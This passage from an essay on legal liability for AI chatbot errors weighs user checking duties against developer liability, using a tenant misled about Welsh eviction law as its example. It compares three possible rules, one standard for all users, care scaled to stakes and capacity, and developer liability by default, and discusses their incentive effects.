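De Chiara and colleagues model expert users who know their own chances of catching an error. Ordinary users catch fewer errors, and each check often costs them more. In the researchers' illustration, a check costs 1% of the possible harm, and their formula implies that checking is never worthwhile if it catches fewer than about 11% of hallucinations. A tenant who rereads an answer about law she doesn't know could easily catch fewer than that. For people like her, the model's logic favours making the developer liable,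 although the researchers did not study such users.

They also point out that if users suffer all the harm themselves, having no liability rule has the same effect as making users liable. The tenant is in roughly that position now. She has every reason to be careful, but potential liability to her gives the developer little reason to improve.

Developers have other reasons to improve their products that the model leaves out, such as customers being able to compare chatbots on public tests. In the model, making users liable works well if everyone can see how accurate the product is. But a published average does not tell a tenant how often a chatbot gets Welsh housing law wrong, so she still cannot reward the developer that gets it right.

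### Does teaching users let companies off?

Critics of AI literacy campaigns worry that they treat a company's problem as the user's personal failing. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) compares them to campaigns that ask people to fight climate change through their shopping. Companies design chatbots to sound confident and encourage people to use them, then add a line telling users to check important information. The critics ask why products that need such warnings are so freely available. They want compensation for harm, safer design, new laws and product recalls, and say that better public AI literacy will not be enough to achieve this.

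The strongest argument against emphasizing users' responsibility is that it can crowd out demands for regulation, because policy debates have room for only a few ideas at a time. The evidence cited for this comes from debates about climate change. The effect may be weaker for AI, since lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been discussing companies' liability and users' education at the same time. But companies have already argued in court that users were careless, as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

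Users need to take some care, however good the product is. In the eviction example, 400 wrong answers remained after the developer's fix, and the developer cannot know that a particular user is about to hand back her keys because of one of them. Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibility, and they think courts were right to penalise lawyers for citing invented cases.

The objection to teaching users is most convincing when a campaign asks them to do something the developer could do better. For example, it would be better to have a chatbot ask users which part of the UK they live in than to teach two million people to mention it. The objection is weak when a campaign teaches people to confirm a deadline before giving up their home, because that also protects them from mistakes by landlords, friends and websites.

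### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would hold every user to one standard, such as checking any answer that matters. Courts could apply it easily, and users would know what was expected of them. It would also protect other people, which is why American judges have been reluctant to excuse false citations by litigants without lawyers. But a standard that every tenant could meet would be too low for lawyers, and many tenants could not meet a higher one.

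Courts could instead scale the required care to the stakes and to the user's abilities. This is close to Judge Learned Hand's formula, but with the burden of taking care measured for the individual user. A court would then expect more of a retired solicitor than of a teenager who asked the same question about a lease. Outcomes would be hard to predict, because the court would have to examine each user's education, money and free time. Negligence law has avoided this kind of inquiry since the haystack case, Vaughan v Menlove (1837). A workable version could rely on facts that are easier to prove, such as whether the user was acting professionally, whether other people depended on the result, and whether the user had access to a free and reliable source.

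A scaled standard might establish that the tenant was not careless, but she would still receive nothing unless the developer was liable for some other reason. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Under current American law, it explains, people generally have to prove that a developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. The alternative is to make developers liable by default and reduce the compensation of users who ignored a risk they knew about.

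| | One standard for all | Care scaled to stakes and capacity | Developer liable by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant, who saw only a general notice | At fault for not checking | Probably not at fault, but paid only if the developer was | Full compensation |
| A tenant who ignored a warning about Wales and a free helpline | At fault for not checking | Largely at fault | Much reduced compensation |
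| A lawyer who filed a chatbot's citations unread | At fault for not checking | Largely at fault | Much reduced compensation |

Default liability would give developers a strong reason to fix common errors. Suppose 5% of the wrong answers about eviction each cost somebody $50,000. With 2,000 errors a year, the developer would owe $5 million. The $1 million fix would reduce the compensation owed to $1 million, so the developer would save money. But the remaining compensation comes to 50 cents per question, which is a lot for a free service. Some developers might respond by blocking questions about eviction, as they might under New York's bill on professional advice. A cap on compensation, or a fund that all developers paid into, would reduce that risk.

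Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This problem may be worse under negligence law, where a developer that finds a risk is easier to blame because the risk was foreseeable. A developer that has to pay whether or not it knew of a risk gains nothing by staying ignorant. If it also pays less to users who ignored a specific warning, it has a reason to publish what it finds.

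Users might become careless if they expected compensation, but the tenant would still have to move out, find another home and spend months on a claim. De Chiara and colleagues found that professionals who would themselves suffer from a bad outcome may keep checking even when the developer is liable. Someone who uses a chatbot to advise other people has less to lose, so there is good reason to expect more care of them.

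Default liability suits ordinary users best if courts define a known risk narrowly. Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm* describes an older American approach in which people who deliberately took a known risk, or even an obvious one, bore the whole loss. If the warning "AI can make mistakes" made every error a known risk, developers could restore that approach simply by displaying it. The developer should have to prove that the user knew about the particular danger, such as the difference between English and Welsh law, and had a practical way to avoid it.
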